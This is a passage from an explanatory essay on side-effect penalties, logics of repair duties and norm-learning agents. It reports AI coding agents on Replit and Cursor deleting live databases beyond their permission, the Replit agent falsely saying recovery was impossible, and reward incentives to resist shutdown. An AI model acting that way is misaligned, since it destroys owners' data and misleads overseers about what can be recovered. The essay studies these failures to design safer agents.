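Lindner and colleagues object that a reward high enough to stop an agent from undoing its task may also be high enough to make it pursue the finished state and ignore the side effects. The same figures show how this can happen. Suppose a vase stands on the shortest route. Walking through it finishes the task one step sooner, with eleven steps left instead of ten, and the broken vase is a deviation of 0.1 for all eleven. If we leave out the door, the totals are

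- through the vase: 11 − 11λ − 1.1λ = 11 − 12.1λ
- around the vase: 10 − 10λ

The agent now walks around the vase only if λ is above about 0.48, so the useful range shrinks to between 0.48 and 1. Raising the reward for the finished task doesn't help, because it also makes the extra step more valuable. With a reward of 2 per step, the range runs from about 0.95 to 2, so an agent with a λ of 0.5 that used to walk around the vase now breaks it. If the broken vase counts as a deviation of only 0.01, the original range narrows to between 0.9 and 1.

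A designer who lowers λ in large steps could easily miss a range that small. Naiff and Goel add that she may not notice when she has left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that she doesn't.

Another objection is that many tasks have no finished state. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns a reward proportional to the plant's output. Since an idle plant produces nothing, every tonne in the warehouse is a deviation from the initial inaction baseline, and the system could gain by making a tonne, collecting the reward and then destroying the tonne. Rewarding the system for each step that the tonne stays in the warehouse would prevent this, but would also give it a reason never to ship anything.

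Their last objection is that a steady reward gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. At a λ of 0.5, the agent earns 0.5 for each step with the task finished, so an agent switched off after three of the ten steps loses 3.5. With the one-off reward it would lose nothing. A designer could weaken this incentive by giving the agent the reward for the remaining steps at shutdown, as if it were still running, but she would then have to estimate how long the task would have stayed done.

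### Starting the baseline again at each reward

Krakovna also suggested a fallback for designers who can't write a steady reward, which is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. Once the agent has lifted the vase off the belt and collected its reward, the baseline becomes a world in which the vase is on the floor and the agent does nothing more, so putting the vase back would be a deviation.

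The new forecast starts from the last rewarded state, but that state is not the baseline. If it were, the agent would again have a reason to stop other people from changing anything. A newsletter summary described that state as the baseline, and Krakovna corrected the summary in the comments.

The reset also stops the penalty for damage that the agent did before the reward. Suppose the agent knocks over a potted plant on its way to the belt, two steps before it saves the vase. The toppled plant is a deviation of 0.1, and setting it upright would reduce the agent's reward by 0.2. Without a reset, the toppled plant would add λ to the agent's penalty over the next ten steps, so the agent would pick it up if λ were above 0.2. After a reset, the plant is on the floor in the baseline too, so leaving it there adds no penalty, and a measure that counts every difference would penalize the agent for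 picking it up.

Krakovna adds an inaction rollout at each reset, so that the agent is penalized for future effects. This gives the agent a reason to pick up the plant before touching the vase. But if the vase is about to fall, the agent should save it first and see to the plant afterwards, and the reset removes its reason to see to the plant.

The method also assumes that rewards are rare and that the designer gives no small extra rewards for progress. If an agent earned 1 for each coin it collected, every coin would restart the baseline. If it earned something at every step, the baseline would restart at every step and become the stepwise baseline. A designer therefore can't combine the reset with the steady reward.

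### Doing without a clock

Computing the initial inaction baseline also requires knowing how long ago the agent started, because the baseline is what the world would be like now without the agent. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision. The stepwise baseline has this property because it depends only on the previous state.

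Krakovna's post offers two ways to restore it. One is to draw a state at random from the forecast of a world without the agent and use it as the baseline for the whole episode. But if that state comes from before the customer eats the sushi, the baseline contains an uneaten dish, and the agent has a reason to take the plate away.

Alternatively, the designer can apply a single penalty at the start. Krakovna explained in the comments that one could pick a random number N, forecast N steps of the agent's plan and N steps of inaction, and compare the results. On average, the penalty for an open door then grows with the time it stays open. This requires a complete model of the environment, whereas forecasting only inaction requires just a model of what happens when the agent does nothing. Like Lindner's suggestion at the red light, it also leaves the agent with no reason to keep to its low-penalty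 plan once the penalty has been applied.

Adding a clock to the state would avoid both problems, at the price of giving the agent more situations to learn about.

### The cured patient

Suppose a medical agent cures a patient who would otherwise have died, and earns a reward of 1 for each time step he stays healthy. He goes back to work, moves house and has children. None of this would have happened without the agent, so the penalty counts all of it, but the reward covers only his health.

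If the rest of the patient's life adds a deviation of 0.3 per step, confining him to his room avoids a penalty of 3λ over ten steps. If the agent loses 0.2 once by confining him, it gains overall whenever λ is above about 0.07. The agent closes the door only when λ is above 0.2, so any λ that makes it close the door also makes it lock up the patient. The formula penalizes his life and the open door in the same way because both are deviations that earn no reward.

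*Low impact*, a page from Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, describes a grimmer version, in which an AI system cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was. A steady reward for every surviving cancer patient would protect those patients, but the system could still kill other people.

Krakovna's criterion gives the right answer here if the "objective" includes the reasons for wanting the cure, but the remedy requires the designer to write those reasons into the reward. Lindner and colleagues suggest reading them from a causal graph instead, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Everything downstream of the goal state would count as a consequence of the task, and the agent would have to leave it alone but could undo anything else. The patient's job and children are downstream of his recovery, so the agent couldn't interfere with them, but it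 could close a door it had opened on its way to the ward. Lindner and colleagues have worked this out only for tasks with a definite goal state.

The proposal allows too much, for a reason given in *low impact*. Suppose the task is to paint all cars pink, and the agent uses paint made of tiny machines that copy themselves. The owners' surprise and the spread of the machines are both downstream of the cars being pink. One possible test would allow an effect only if most ways of doing the task would have it. This would separate the two effects, since almost any pink paint is visible and hardly any copies itself. But *low impact* raises the good objection that when an agent shuts down a nuclear power station, people want it to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if most ways of shutting the station down would release some.

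### A well, a return trip and a footpath

Sometimes the owner asks for something dangerous, such as a well in a garden where a child might fall in. After digging the well, the agent should cover it, because filling it would undo the task and leaving it open would be reckless. The criterion is little help, because it only identifies which effects to undo, and covering the well leaves it in place.

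Here the simple remedy does better than the causal-graph proposal. The baseline world has no well, so a forecast that a child will fall in counts as a deviation, which gives the agent a reason to fit a cover. The steady reward for having a well gives it a reason not to fill the hole. Under the causal-graph proposal, the child's fall is downstream of the finished well, so the agent would have to let it happen.

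The remedy also works for a door that must stay open for the return trip. The open door serves the task while the agent is out but not once it is home, so neither label fits throughout. The agent can instead compare how much reward it would lose by closing the door or leaving it open. Suppose closing and reopening the door reduces the agent's total reward by 0.4 and λ is 0.5. A closed door avoids a penalty of 0.05 per step, so the agent closes it on the way out only if it will be away for more than eight steps. When it gets home, it gives up 0.2 to close the door if more than four steps remain. If the door locks automatically and the agent has no key, closing it on the way out would also lose the agent its reward for the groceries.

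The criterion itself has a problem with by-products that other people have come to rely on. Suppose an agent clears a path through scrub to reach a broken pump, and the neighbours start using the path to walk to the bus. The path was never part of the objective, so by Krakovna's criterion the agent should replant the scrub. Naiff and Goel's warning about reversing old changes applies here even though nobody asked for the path.

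The penalty might still give the right result. If a neighbour has sold her car because of the path, replanting the scrub would leave her stranded, and she isn't stranded in the baseline world. A measure that counted her being stranded as a larger deviation than the path would give the agent a reason to leave the path in place. A measure based on the agent's own options would probably miss the effect on her.

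### The future-task method

In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue for the initial inaction baseline and introduce the future-task method, a new way of measuring deviation. The method is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place.

The agent's reward is calculated as if, at each step, its current task ended with probability 1 − γ and a new task began from the same state. The new task is to reach a state drawn at random from all possible goal states. If the agent needs n steps to get there, the task is worth γⁿ. The agent earns a bonus for the average value of these hypothetical tasks, weighted by β.

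This bonus alone would make the agent take away the sushi, because eaten sushi can't be used in future tasks. The method therefore caps each task's value at what it would be in the baseline world. This is the same cap that kept an unlocked attic from making up for a broken vase. If the task would take n′ steps in the baseline world, it is worth γ^max(n, n′). Tasks that would have become impossible anyway are worth nothing, so the agent gains nothing by preserving them.

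The table gives the average number of mistakes per episode in their gridworlds. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route jams the box in a corner. In Soko-coin, the agent collects two or three coins among the same number of boxes. The agent gets the reversibility reward for being able to return to its starting state. The method in the last row uses a small neural network to estimate the values, while the methods in the two rows above calculate them exactly.

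| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

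The exact method made no mistakes, but it became impractical with three boxes on a small board. The neural network was still practical there and made about a third as many mistakes as an agent with no extra reward. None of these gridworlds contained a rescued vase to put back or a door to close, so the experiments didn't test the remedy for offsetting.

The method needs that remedy. When nothing is random, it creates the same incentives as discounted relative reachability, and the agent using that measure put the vase back in Turner's "Offset" test.

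Choosing the weight is also harder with a steady reward. Krakovna and colleagues used the highest weight, β, at which the agent still earned the full reward for its current task. That works when the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal, however long it takes. But when the agent earns 1 for every step after finishing, walking around the vase earns only 10 of a possible 11, so a designer who insists on the full reward has to choose a weight at which the agent breaks the vase. The looser standard they used for the neural network, 90% of the full reward, would narrowly allow the detour, which earns about 91%.

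They suggest that designers could learn from people which future tasks are likely. This may be more promising than the steady reward, because it could separate the two kinds of offsetting without a list of task effects. People are unlikely to ask for a broken vase, so the agent would lose nothing by leaving the vase on the floor, but they often want a closed door. Each task would have to describe only part of the world, such as the door being closed, rather than a complete state. Once the vase has broken in the baseline world, every complete state still reachable there contains a broken vase, so ruling those out would leave no tasks to count.

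By 2021, Krakovna accepted that a useful penalty needs some information about what people want. She said on the AXRP podcast that the weights on different options could carry this information. She thought, though she wasn't certain, that a separate term for low impact would at least be easier to interpret than a reward that mixes everything together.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Researchers have since begun applying side-effect penalties to agents built on language models, which write code and operate software. When *TheMCPCompany* (2025) gave such agents access to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine, an irreversible action. The paper calls for ways to limit side effects without limiting the actions available to the agent.

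The newer penalties mostly judge one action at a time. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) chooses the stepwise inaction baseline, partly because it penalizes each action only once. But in the open-door example, the repeated penalty at every step gave the agent a reason to close the door. *LCO* (2026) addresses language-model agents that become more helpful but less safe as they respond to feedback. It treats them as receiving a reward for progress and a penalty for the possible side effects of each action. Since each penalty depends only on the present state and action, a later repair doesn't reduce an earlier penalty.

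*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* has the most developed version. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, score each action the agent is considering and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of scores. The method restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent, and it substantially reduced unethical acts in a set of text-based games while preserving the agent's reward. Rates of bad outcomes stayed close to the researchers' targets.

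These tests are far more realistic than gridworlds, but the formula can discourage repair. Suppose an agent has deleted a file, and an overseer scores restoring it at 0.9 and doing nothing at 0.2. Because the penalty uses absolute differences, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.7λ for restoring the file. The algorithm also raises λ after a bad outcome, so the penalty for repair increases just after the damage. The agent may restore the file anyway if its own score for doing so is high enough. The framework also lets a designer define the cautious alternative as the action that does least harm by some known measure, and restoring the file might then carry no penalty.

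*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) avoids the search for a useful λ by ranking the agent's goals. Deferring to people comes first, followed by keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and finally doing the task. The weights are so far apart that the penalty for any impact above a minimum size exceeds the largest possible task reward. This is like setting λ above 1 in the door example, which makes the agent give up the task. Nayebi's agent can therefore do useful work only if its impact measure barely counts the task's effects, which again requires specifying those effects.

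Software offers a rough way to identify them, because a program can list exactly what an action changed. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well language models predict the results of actions in software, grades actions by what they change. An action is at level 0 if it changes nothing, level 1 if it changes one item that it names, level 2 if it changes several such items, and level 3 if it changes anything it doesn't name. A penalty on level 3 would catch many accidents. But a command to delete a virtual machine names the machine, so GPT-5's mistake would count as level 1 if nothing else changed. Recognizing it as a mistake would require comparing the command with what the user had asked for.

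## Can the duty to repair be written as a rule of its own?

A side-effect penalty produces repair only indirectly. An agent closes the door because leaving it open keeps lowering its reward, and it puts the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt for the same reason. A designer could instead write an explicit rule that if the agent has caused damage, it must repair it.

Philosophers call the duty to repair a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only once someone has broken another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples, such as apologising to a friend you have hurt or paying a fine for an overdue book. These duties are easy to understand but hard to write in a formal language.

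### Chisholm's puzzle with a vase

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the difficulty in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out his example. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. In the example, he doesn't go.

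A puzzle of the same form arises with a robot and a vase. In the formulas, b means "the robot breaks the vase", r means "the robot repairs the vase", ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", and O means "it ought to be that".

| Statement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The robot ought not to break the vase | O(¬b) |
| It ought to be that, if the robot doesn't break the vase, it doesn't repair it | O(¬b → ¬r) |
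| If the robot breaks the vase, it ought to repair it | b → O(r) |
| The robot breaks the vase | b |

All four statements seem compatible. (The ban on repairing an unbroken vase is reasonable, since nobody wants glue on it.)

In standard deontic logic, the best-known formal logic of obligation, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, that is, every world where everything is as it should be. In every ideal world the robot leaves the vase whole and therefore doesn't repair it, so O(¬r) follows. But the robot has broken the vase, so O(r) also follows. An axiom of the logic rules out contradictory obligations, so the four statements are inconsistent.

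Moving the O removes the contradiction but makes the duty to repair redundant. Suppose we write the duty as O(b → r). The robot breaks nothing in an ideal world, so "if the robot breaks the vase, it repairs it" is automatically true there, as is "if the robot breaks the vase, it sets fire to the curtains". The new formula therefore follows from the ban on breaking the vase. Writing the ban on needless repairs as ¬b → O(¬r) has a similar result, because that formula is automatically true once the robot has broken the vase.

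Giving up the axiom doesn't help much either. The robot would still be obligated both to repair the vase and not to repair it, and in the usual systems one such conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. These systems also combine separate obligations into one, so the robot would be obligated to leave the vase unbroken and repair it, which makes no sense.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones published a response in 2002 that distinguishes ideal from actual obligations. Ideally, the robot would neither break the vase nor repair it, but once the vase is broken, the robot's actual obligation is to repair it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. The second objection seems less serious once the vase is broken, because the robot can then fulfil only the actual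 obligation.

### Ranking the outcomes

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) traces the failure to the division of worlds into ideal and non-ideal. Once the robot has broken the vase, no repair can make the world ideal, so the logic cannot represent repair as an improvement. It needs at least three levels, with an intact vase at the top, a broken but repaired vase in the middle, and an unrepaired one at the bottom.

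Logicians have worked with such rankings since the late 1960s. As *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* explains, B is obligatory given A if B is true in all the best worlds where A is true. The vase is intact in the best worlds overall, so the robot ought not to break it. In the best worlds where the vase is intact, it has no glue on it, so the robot ought not to glue an intact vase. In the best worlds where the robot broke the vase, the robot repairs it, so a robot that broke the vase ought to repair it. All three obligations hold without contradiction because each depends on a different set of worlds.

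A single reward function can express this ranking without a special logic. One example is the partial refund that made a robot both avoid breaking vases and repair them after accidents. With a penalty of 1 for breaking a vase and 0.5 back for repairing it, the total is 0 for an intact vase, −0.5 for a repaired one and −1 for one left broken.

But someone has to decide that the intact vase ranks highest. If the owner wants an egg for an omelette, the broken egg ranks above the intact one. The initial inaction baseline also ranks outcomes, and in the conveyor belt example the broken vase comes first. An agent that puts the rescued vase back on the belt is obeying a contrary-to-duty obligation: change nothing, and if you have changed something, change it back. The agent goes wrong because the rescue counts as damage under this baseline, not because of the obligation's form.

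Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, makes a related point about norms that define what counts as what. A ban on violating patient privacy doesn't mention any particular file, so a computer can apply the ban only if it also has a rule that opening file X counts as violating privacy. A duty to repair damage likewise needs rules under which a cracked vase counts as damage and a cracked egg doesn't.

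### Chains of reparation

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, write a duty and its repair as one norm. In their notation, A ⊗ B means that A is obligatory and that B is the reparation if A fails. Chains can have more than two links:

don't break the vase ⊗ repair it ⊗ pay for it

Lang (2020) cites the intended reading, in which each link becomes obligatory when the previous one fails, and it compensates for that failure. Governatori and Rotolo call a situation ideal if the robot doesn't break the vase, sub-ideal if it breaks the vase but fulfils a later link, and non-ideal if it fulfils no link.

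Their system builds the chains itself. If one norm requires A and another requires B whenever A fails, the system joins them into A ⊗ B. In the vase puzzle, this leaves two norms, "don't break the vase ⊗ repair it" and "if the vase is intact, don't repair it". Once the vase is broken, the second norm no longer applies. Repairing the vase is sub-ideal and leaving it broken is non-ideal, so the robot ought to repair it.

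However, "sub-ideal" covers both a repaired vase and one the robot has only paid for, and an owner who inherited the vase would care about the difference. Governatori and Rotolo leave finer grading for later work. Sometimes the order of the reparations doesn't matter. In their example, John eats a cake meant for his mother's guests, and she tells him to buy another or apologise. Governatori and Rotolo represent this with two chains that list the reparations in opposite orders.

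They also describe a reparation as a kind of exception to the main duty, which lets a person choose between fulfilling the duty and accepting the sanction. That is risky with an agent that maximizes reward, because it will break the vase whenever the sanction is small enough. The chain ranks "intact" above "repaired" without setting the size of the gap, so a designer has to choose the numbers before an agent can learn from them.

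### Agents that learn such norms

Emery Neufeld and colleagues at TU Wien train reinforcement-learning agents to follow norms, and an early version of their method had the same weakness as standard deontic logic. In Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), a theorem prover checked the agent's actions against a set of norms, and the agent was penalized for violations. The method didn't rank forbidden actions by severity, so an agent that had already broken its main duty had no incentive to make up for it. The paper acknowledged the problem and suggested graded penalties. In 2024, Neufeld addressed it by counting violations, so that an agent that breaks a duty commits one violation if it makes the repair and two if it doesn't.

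The group's later work uses restraining bolts. In the original 2019 version, a designer writes conditions on the agent's history in a formal language, and the agent earns extra reward for satisfying them. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows why this method fails for norms that apply only in certain situations. An agent satisfies "if you are at a tree, don't cut wood" at every step it spends away from trees, so it can collect reward by wasting time.

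They give a small example in which a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. With a typical discount factor of 0.9, the reward for compliance has to exceed about 103 per step before the merchant leaves the wood alone. But above about 60 per step, the merchant does better to stay where bandits are attacking it and collect the reward until the episode ends. So no reward is high enough to protect the wood and low enough to keep the merchant from staying with the bandits. A reward for "repairing whatever you have broken" could cause the same problem, since an agent that has broken nothing would earn it at every step.

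Neufeld and colleagues therefore penalize violations instead, with a separate penalty for each norm. Their "pacifist" merchant loses 5 for entering a dangerous area, and another 120 if bandits attack it there and it doesn't surrender its goods. The experimenters forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it surrendered its goods as the norm required. It then avoided a second one, although the route through it offered more to collect. The merchant did this only because the system reset after each violation. Without the reset, it would have incurred the penalty whether or not it entered the second area, so it would have had no reason to avoid it.

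They had found the figures of 5 and 120 by trial and error. Their *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) calculates the smallest penalties that work, which came to 2.9 and 67.7 for these norms. The penalty for not surrendering is much larger, presumably because the merchant gives up so much when it hands over its goods. The paper proves that the resulting agent keeps violations to a minimum, but the calculation is slow. It took about two and a half hours for another pair of norms on the same small map.

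In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) moved to neural networks and the arcade game Pac-Man. Eating ghosts earns points, but one norm forbade it. A conflicting norm with higher priority required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. A contrary-to-duty norm required it to stop for one turn after eating a ghost. They tested 100 combinations of penalties to find suitable ones, then trained agents with two standard methods. They averaged the results over 20 agents per method, each of which played 10,000 games.

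| Average per game | Method 1 (DQN), no norms | Method 1, all three norms | Method 2 (PPO), no norms | Method 2, all three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosts eaten against the ban | 3.71 | 0.86 | 3.64 | 1.10 |
| Failures to eat a ghost in time | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Failures to stop afterwards | 3.43 | 0 | 3.39 | 0.003 |
| Score | 1490 | 856 | 1498 | 1030 |

The agents learned the contrary-to-duty norm almost perfectly. With the second method, they failed to stop about once in 300 games. They also ate about the one ghost that the higher-priority norm required, so the norm for what to do afterwards didn't lead them to eat more.

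These results show that agents can learn a duty that depends on an earlier violation, but not that they can learn to repair damage. Stopping for a turn is a penance that doesn't restore the eaten ghost, and surrendering goods to bandits ends an attack without restoring anything the merchant damaged. The researchers also wrote every norm by hand and supplied the facts that trigger it.

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a way to check a trained agent by forcing it to violate its main duty and then working out what it ought to do next. In one example, an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, ought to place an order. A tester could likewise push a robot's arm into a vase and see whether the robot fetches glue to mend it. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) extends restraining bolts so that an agent may break a norm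 when the values behind the norm justify it. Such an agent might break a window to reach a child in a fire, but it would need a further norm to make it board up the window afterwards.

### A repair rule built from the legal conditions

The conditions that courts attach to remedial duties suggest what a repair norm for an agent might contain. The following rule is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An agent must repair a harm, or prevent it if it hasn't happened yet, when

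1. the agent's own earlier action caused the harm or the danger of it,
2. actions of that kind tend to cause harms of that kind,
3. the agent knows about the harm or danger, or would know if it checked,
4. the agent can do something about it at a reasonable cost, and
5. the harm isn't part of the task, and the repair wouldn't undo the task.

Suppose the agent loses 0.5 whenever it breaks something, another 0.5 if it then neglects a repair that the rule requires, and 0.2 whenever it makes a repair.

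If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to fetch a cup, all five conditions hold. Moving around a room often knocks things over, the robot's camera shows the pieces, and nobody asked the robot to break the vase. The robot has already lost 0.5, and it now repairs the vase because it would lose 0.2 by repairing it and 0.5 by leaving it broken.

If the vase was already broken when the robot arrived, the robot didn't cause the damage, so it has no duty to repair the vase and loses nothing by leaving the pieces alone. If the rule didn't require the robot to have caused the damage, the robot would have to repair everything the family had broken.

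The open door also meets all five conditions. Wind often blows in through open doors, closing one takes little effort, and by Krakovna's criterion the open door isn't part of the task. Strictly speaking, the duty to close it isn't a contrary-to-duty obligation, because the agent did nothing wrong by opening it. Under the chain "don't open the door ⊗ close it", every trip to the store would count as a violation. The rule therefore applies whenever the agent causes a danger, whether or not it broke a norm. This follows the American continuing-risk rule rather than the German majority view.

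In the conveyor belt example, the agent put the vase on the floor, but an intact vase on the floor isn't a harm, so there is nothing to repair. Putting it back would also undo the task. If the agent put it back anyway, it would lose 0.5 for breaking the vase and another 0.5 if it left the pieces there.

The table compares the rule with plain penalties, assuming a one-time task reward, a suitable penalty weight, and a deviation measure that registers damage the agent could repair. The last row adds the customer who is about to eat sushi from the belt.

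| Case | Starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline with rollout | Repair rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke the vase | Repairs it | Repairs it | Leaves it | Repairs it |
| The vase was already broken | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| The agent opened the door | Closes it | Closes it | Leaves it open | Closes it |
| The agent took the vase off the belt | Leaves it off | Puts it back | Leaves it off | Leaves it off |
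| A customer is about to eat the sushi | Takes the plate away | Doesn't interfere | Doesn't interfere | Doesn't interfere |

The rule gives the right answer in every row, but this is weak evidence for it, because its conditions were chosen with these cases in mind. It also uses more information than any of the penalties.

### What the rule needs to know

A vase the robot broke may look exactly like one that was already broken. A reward that depends only on the present state of the room can't distinguish them, so the rule needs a record of causes. Restraining bolts already include a simple memory. Each norm has a small automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as relevant events occur. A vase would need three states: the robot hasn't broken it, has broken it, or has repaired it. Ten vases then have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations of states, which is a lot to track for a method that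 stores a value for every situation. A neural network that receives the states as inputs, as in the Pac-Man experiments, would need only 30 extra inputs.

The stepwise baseline's comparisons of forecasts could supply much of the record. The stepwise penalty uses each comparison once and then discards it. In the open-door case, the repair rule would instead store the result until a new forecast showed that the vase was safe. In the red-light case, accelerating would add an entry for the pedestrian, and braking would remove it.

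But such comparisons identify too many causes. Suppose a neighbour sees the robot leave the house, gets distracted and drops her own vase. She wouldn't have dropped it if the robot had stayed in, but leaving a house doesn't typically cause this kind of harm. The condition about typical harms excludes this case, but someone has to specify which harms are typical.

The agent also has reasons to interfere with the record. If it had to repair only the damage it knew about, it could save effort by not checking for damage, so the rule includes damage it would have found by checking. It shouldn't keep the record itself, since it could gain by leaving things out. Neufeld and colleagues assume that a separate component correctly reports which facts hold, and they warn that errors in these reports would cause unjustified penalties and missed ones. An agent could also throw away the pieces of a vase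 to make repair impossible. A third link in the chain, such as a duty to tell the owner, would still apply in that case.

The rule also needs a description of the task that is detailed enough for the agent to check particular effects against it. A single reward for lifting the vase doesn't show whether the owner wants it to stay on the floor, and "go to the store" doesn't mention doors. For a newly dug well, the description should show that the owner wants the well but doesn't want a child to fall in. The rule then requires the agent to cover the well and forbids it from filling the hole.

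The description alone isn't enough, because the rule also relies on the word "harm". Replacing "harm" with "change" would avoid having to specify what is harmful, but the rule would then require the agent to undo the cured patient's new job. The job is a change that the agent caused, knows about and could reverse, and it isn't part of the task.

A designer who can describe the task this well could also write the steady reward that Krakovna recommends. The repair rule still has one advantage, since it doesn't count a finished task against the agent. With the steady reward, a penalty heavy enough to make the agent close the door might also make it abandon its task. Under the repair rule, the designer could raise the penalty for neglecting a repair from 0.5 to 50 without this risk, because the agent can avoid the penalty by making the repair and incurs none when a repair is impossible.

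A very large penalty for causing damage in the first place, by contrast, could keep an agent from acting at all. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. The car never leaves the garage because every trip carries some risk of a collision.

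## Should an agent repair damage without being asked?

The repair rule assumes that an agent should start mending what it has broken as soon as it can. A plumber who drills through a water pipe could start patching it, but he could also turn off the water, tell the owner, or ask whether she wants the pipe patched or replaced. An AI agent that has damaged something can likewise stop, report, ask, repair, or combine these. The law's standard of reasonable steps allows these other responses, since Evans needed only to call an ambulance.

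Stopping means making no further changes to whatever the agent has damaged. It is usually a safe first step, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in neither. Reporting means telling the owner what happened. Asking means also waiting for the owner's answer before acting.

### When to wait for the owner

Waiting for the owner's answer does more harm when the damage is growing. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent changes a setting and an online shop starts charging the wrong prices, losing $2 a minute. The owner takes 30 minutes to answer, so waiting costs $60. The agent thinks it knows the right setting, but a wrong repair would cost $500. If there is a one in ten chance that the agent is wrong, repairing at once has an expected cost of $50, which is less than the cost of waiting. If the chance is one in five,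 the expected cost rises to $100, and the agent should ask first.

More generally, an immediate repair is better when

q × L < h × t + c

where q is the chance that the repair goes wrong, L is the further damage it would then do, h is the harm per minute, t is the number of minutes until the owner answers, and c is the cost of interrupting her. The formula assumes that the owner would choose correctly.

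When harm is spreading, the agent often needs only to stop the spread and can leave the repair until the owner answers. If the agent can close the shop's checkout, for example, and a closed checkout loses only 0.5 per minute, a 30-minute wait loses 15. The agent should then ask even if its repair would work nine times in ten.

The drawbacks of interrupting people matter most when the mistake is small. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, warns that constant requests to confirm trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything. An agent that has mistyped a word in a file and still has the original should correct the word without asking and mention the correction.

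For larger mistakes, q is probably higher than the agent's usual error rate, because an agent that has just broken something may have misunderstood the situation. Its repair can also destroy what someone else needs. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its set of engineering tasks for AI agents. An agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's history and recover work that teammates lost when someone deleted their branches. Removing the passwords requires discarding old versions that no branch points to, and the lost work exists only in such versions, so an agent that removes the passwords first permanently destroys the work.

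The data belongs to the owner, and she may want to keep the damaged version for an investigation or replace the whole system instead of repairing it. Her ownership is a reason to ask her even when the agent would have chosen equally well. The formula omits this reason because it includes the owner only as someone who knows the right answer.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, but the agent deleted his live database. It then told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version. In posts that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent was wrong and the rollback worked.

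Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but the summary on the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page still lists significant data loss. Lemkin's own posts are closest to the event, and in all three accounts the agent was wrong about recovery. He suspected that it had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. In either case, a customer who trusted the agent's report would have given up data he could still get back.

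Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and developing a planning-only mode for the agent. A few days later, according to Vanlightly, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a man who was trying it out.

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. While working in a test environment, it found credentials that didn't match. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent tried to fix the mismatch without asking for help, by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. This wiped out the live database and its backups, which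 were on the same volume. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that Railway's system didn't require confirmation.

The founder, Jer Crane, published his account as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The deletion took nine seconds. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data. It later restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

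In both cases the customer was first told, wrongly, that the data was gone for good. An agent that believed this might have built a new database in place of the old one, which could have overwritten data that was still recoverable. The PocketOS deletion was itself an attempt at repair that nobody had asked for. The repair rule would not have required that attempt, because the agent had apparently found the mismatch rather than caused it.

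These cases come mostly from customers' accounts, and they don't show how often agents repair their mistakes successfully, since a successful repair rarely makes the news. Crane himself blamed the systems around the model more than the model. Better systems for undoing actions would have made both agents' mistakes much less serious.

### How agents undo their actions

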